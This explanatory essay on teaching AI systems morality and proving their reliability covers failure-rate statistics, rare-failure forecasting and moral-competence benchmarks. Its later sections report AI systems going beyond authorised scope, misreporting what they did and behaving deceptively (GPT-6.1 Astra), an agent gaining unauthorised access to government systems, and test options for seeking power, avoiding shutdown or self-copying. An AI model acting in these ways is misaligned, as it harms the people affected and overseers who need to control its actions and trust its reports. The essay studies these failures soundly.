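Hume's point applies to children as much as to machines. A child who hears her parents say "don't!" learns that they disapprove, but it doesn't follow that she did anything wrong. If the gap between "is" and "ought" made moral learning impossible, nobody could teach a child right from wrong. The problem of choosing raters also has a close parallel in childhood, since parents choose schools, books and babysitters partly by moral standards that the child hasn't yet learned.

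The example of slavery counts against human education too, because generations of children learned to accept it. But a network trained only to match its labels is adjusted until its answers match them, and nothing similar happens automatically to an adult who rejects what her teachers taught. The objection is therefore stronger against that method of training than against learning from other people in general.

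Génova and colleagues intend their criticism of imitation to apply to people, and they advise encouraging children to think critically as well as to copy. Yet small children start by copying, so imitation can hardly be useless as a first stage. Sparrow's claims about remorse and personal responsibility don't count against teaching people, who can feel remorse and take responsibility. But his remark about textbooks does count against teaching people. He notes that the main principles of ethics would fit in a short handout, and that there is little evidence that ethics courses or a career teaching ethics make anyone a better person.

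Moral disagreement is a smaller problem for parents than for the designers of a widely used model. Parents don't have to combine everybody's views into one answer, and their children soon meet families who think differently. Neighbours may notice if one set of parents teaches a mistaken rule, but they may be less likely to notice if many of them have heard the same mistake from a model that millions of people consult.

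## How could a trained system be shown to be reliable?

Even if the bus company has decided that its machine should follow its passengers' considered judgement, it still has to show that the machine's failure rate in use is below a stated limit.

Showing that a system is reliable takes different data from training it, and a machine that needs very few training examples can still need a great many test cases. MedEthEx learned from four labelled cases, and a small language model got 87% of Norm Bank cases right after training on about 1,400 examples. We can't work out from the size of either training set how many tests would rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

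### Counting clean tests

Say the machine fails on a share *p* of rides, and the company tests it on *n* rides picked independently and at random. As in the proof of the PAC bound, the chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To state a limit with 95% confidence, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the machine fails on less than about 1% of rides.

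| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate, with a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 every 100 days |

Even three million tests without a failure are compatible with failures on most days. If the true failure rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one failure on any given day would be 63%. Showing that the system averages no more than one failure a year would take about 1.1 billion tests without a failure.

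A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the designers respond by retraining the network, strictly speaking they have to start counting again, because it is now a different network.

Somebody also has to judge every test. Three million judgements is more than twice the number of examples in Delphi's training set, and at one minute each they would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. The judges will also make mistakes. If they wrongly object to one good decision in 1,000, they will raise about 3,000 false alarms, and the company will have to investigate them all to find out whether the system really failed. The second premise of the data-requirement argument therefore applies more strongly to testing than to training.

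If a machine's task is narrow enough, people can check its answer to every possible input. MedEthEx can receive only 18 combinations of scores, so an ethicist could check them all in an afternoon. The only remaining question would be whether health workers score their patients correctly.

### When the test cases differ from the real ones

Like the PAC guarantee, the rule of three holds only if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the machine meets in use. Suppose the company tests only daytime rides, but 1% of real rides are at night, and the machine fails on one night ride in 1,000. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit that three million tests without a failure seemed to establish. Another three million daytime tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

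The test cases must also be independent. A company could turn 3,000 rides into three million test cases by describing each ride in 1,000 ways. This would be a good check on whether wording affects the verdict, but it would still cover only 3,000 situations.

One remedy is to test on records of real use, or to release the system to a few users first. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a trial doesn't account for changes over time. People may also use a system in new ways once they learn what it can do, and those who want it to misbehave will adapt their requests to it.

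### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict rare failures from far fewer tests. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. Estimating it shows how close a model came to failing, even when it passed the test.

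The method then looks at how the worst requests get worse as their number grows. Suppose the company estimates the probability of a bad decision for 1,000 rides. The worst 1% of rides have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues assume that it keeps shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of rides:

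| Rides | Probability of a bad decision on the worst ride |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extend it.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

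A second experiment is closer to machine ethics. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice, made from a smaller sample of the instructions, were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no instructions in the smaller sample had made the bad choice the more likely one.

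*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly splits 7,725 queries, made from 309 originals with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for real use. Harm estimates from the evaluation set reliably predicted the risk in the rest.

These methods get more information from each test, but they replace some of the missing tests with an assumption about the shape of the tail. If the worst rides involve a kind of situation that never appeared among the first 1,000, the ten highest values won't show any sign of it. Both papers also drew their test cases and their "real" cases from the same source. Jones and colleagues say so, and add that their forecasts depend on which requests happen to be in the small set and never covered more than a thousandfold increase. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to delay a release, but using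 one as proof that a release is safe would be much riskier.

### Testing for reasons

If nobody can run enough tests, evidence about why a machine gives its answers might help. We trust an experienced bus driver after seeing her make far fewer than three million decisions, partly because we think she understands what she is doing.

In 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for such tests in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes it through an interview with one of the group, the philosopher Joshua May. The researchers distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them based on morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale.

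The roadmap lists three obstacles. The first is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. Language models have processed the standard dilemmas along with the commentary on them, so testers need new questions for which the familiar answer is wrong. The second is that the right verdict depends on many features of a situation. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should therefore change relevant and irrelevant details separately and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. The third is that morality varies between cultures and domains. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this problem, and suggest a global effort to write culturally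 specific tests.

Few existing tests meet these demands. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed how researchers evaluate moral competence. According to *Position* (2026), they found that even studies that examine a model's justifications mostly check surface features or collect subjective ratings, and don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to grade the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 dilemmas in which the model either advises a person or acts by itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about them should include or avoid, each weighted from −3 to +3. Another language model checks whether a response meets each criterion. The table shows the share of criteria that each of 14 models satisfied in its thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before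 its answer.

| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1%, 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1%, 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9%, 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0%, 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0%, 85.5% |

On *MoReBench*, the models did best at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations. Their scores in mathematics and coding didn't predict their *MoReBench* scores. Within several model families, the smallest model did best, perhaps because small models write out more of their steps.

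It isn't clear what a good score would be, so these percentages may not be as poor as they look. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The similar averages are good evidence that the criteria were even-handed, but careful human experts still fell far short of full marks.

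In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, three leading models' lists covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

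This shows that the models know most of what philosophers consider relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they can decide well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Yet in Oh and Demberg's experiment, a Mistral model of the same size almost never made the same choice across all 16 wordings of a dilemma, so a high score on the coverage test is not much evidence of reliability.

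All of this also depends on the judge. *MoReBench*'s judge scored 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human experts, who didn't always agree with each other. A judge like that can compare models, but it can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares using one language model to judge another to students marking each other's homework. It proposes instead checking whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter.

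A stability check tests whether a model gives matching answers to two cases that should be judged alike. Nobody has to know the right answer to either case, so a program could generate millions of pairs and remove much of the work of labelling tests. But a model that consistently fails to account for the same moral consideration would pass.

### From judgement to conduct

All the tests described so far grade what a model writes about a case. A machine on a bus has to act, and it may act against its own judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring this directly. Researchers first ask the model, as an outside observer, which option in a scenario is right. They then make it the agent in the same scenario and log what it does. The standard is the model's own verdict, so any difference is a contradiction and not just a disagreement with the raters.

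The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and that models that score well on moral judgement can act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its assigned scope and then took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it could tell it was in a simulation. Still, a test that only asked the model whether the action was within scope would have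 marked its answer correct.

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. The reports don't say whether the model would have condemned the same conduct if asked, so this is evidence of bad conduct but not necessarily of a gap between judgement and conduct.

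The episode also shows that developers can catch common failures before release without millions of tests. If a model misbehaves in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 runs is only about 5%. However, 100 runs are too few to show that a failure is rare.

### Is it enough to match people?

Shaw and colleagues think the demand for proof is unfair. They argue that nobody can show in advance that a person will never do wrong, so a machine shouldn't have to meet any standard that people may not meet themselves. In their view, it need only do at least as well as we do, as with self-driving cars. Some writers think machines already meet this standard in moral reasoning. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says current systems are probably better at it than the median human.

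Holding the machine to the human standard would make testing much easier. If bus drivers make a serious moral mistake in one decision out of 10,000, then 30,000 tests without such a mistake would be enough to show that the machine does no worse. But the company would first have to measure the drivers' failure rate on the same kinds of ride.

The objection about scale is only partly right, because a machine that fails as often as people do adds mistakes only when it makes decisions that nobody made before. Suppose 5,000 drivers each make 200 decisions a day, with one mistake in 10,000. Together they make a million decisions and 100 mistakes a day. A machine that takes over all their decisions and fails equally often will also make 100 mistakes a day, so passengers are no worse off on average. If a cheap machine makes ten million decisions a day because it also comments on every passenger's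 behaviour, the same failure rate will produce 1,000 mistakes a day.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem. Suppose a passenger is ill in an unusual way, and each driver has a 10% chance of failing to notice. If she takes three buses and the drivers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss her illness is 0.1%. If the buses instead run copies of one network, which has a 10% chance of having learned to overlook her symptoms, the chance that all three miss her illness is 10%, because every copy would have the same flaw. Each bus's average failure rate is the same in both cases. Human drivers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, since drivers share training and prejudices, but drivers vary more than copies do. However, a single correction can repair all the copies.

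Shaw and colleagues' own proposal would add to the correlation. They suggest using a group of machines that learn from each other's decisions until they agree. If *x*ᵢ stands for machine *i*'s position on some question, it changes at the rate

−Σ αᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ),

where the sum covers the machines it is in contact with and αᵢⱼ is how much it trusts each one. Two machines that start at 0.2 and 0.6 and trust each other equally will both end up at 0.4. Shaw and colleagues cite a proof that such groups converge if the machines are in contact often enough. The proof guarantees stability, but the machines would settle on 0.4 whether or not 0.4 was right, and the disagreement that might have exposed a mistake would be gone. Varying the trust allows separate clusters to form, which keeps some of the diversity.

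Shaw and colleagues also require more of a machine than that it fail no more often than people do. Its principles should be consistent, apply to everyone in its society, adapt to new communities and be as few as possible. Most people would struggle to be consistent, so Shaw and colleagues don't quite follow their own rule of holding machines to a human standard. They are probably right to make this exception, because consistency is one of the few moral qualities that designers can test without labels.

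The standard people meet also includes accountability. A driver who leaves a sick passenger behind has to explain herself and may lose her job. A machine can't answer for its conduct, so its makers and users have to, and they can do that only if they know what it did. For accountability, GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports are as worrying as its unauthorised actions.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to research health spending gained unauthorised access to government systems in Australia. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, which summarises a Live Science report, OpenAI took almost three months to inform the authorities. The lawyer Everett Lupton said that companies need access restrictions, detailed logs and automatic shutdown because no person can track every action of an agent that makes many decisions quickly. OpenAI later apologised and promised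 to support the affected agencies, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*.

Shaw and colleagues would also excuse a machine's mistakes until it has had time to learn its society's values, as we excuse a child's. A bus company could allow for this by starting with a small trial on real rides, in which the machine made 1,000 decisions a day while a driver watched and could overrule it. After a month without a failure, the company could put the machine's failure rate below about one in 10,000. But passengers would suffer the consequences of any mistake the driver missed, and the driver may not be watching closely after seeing the machine get 29,000 decisions right.
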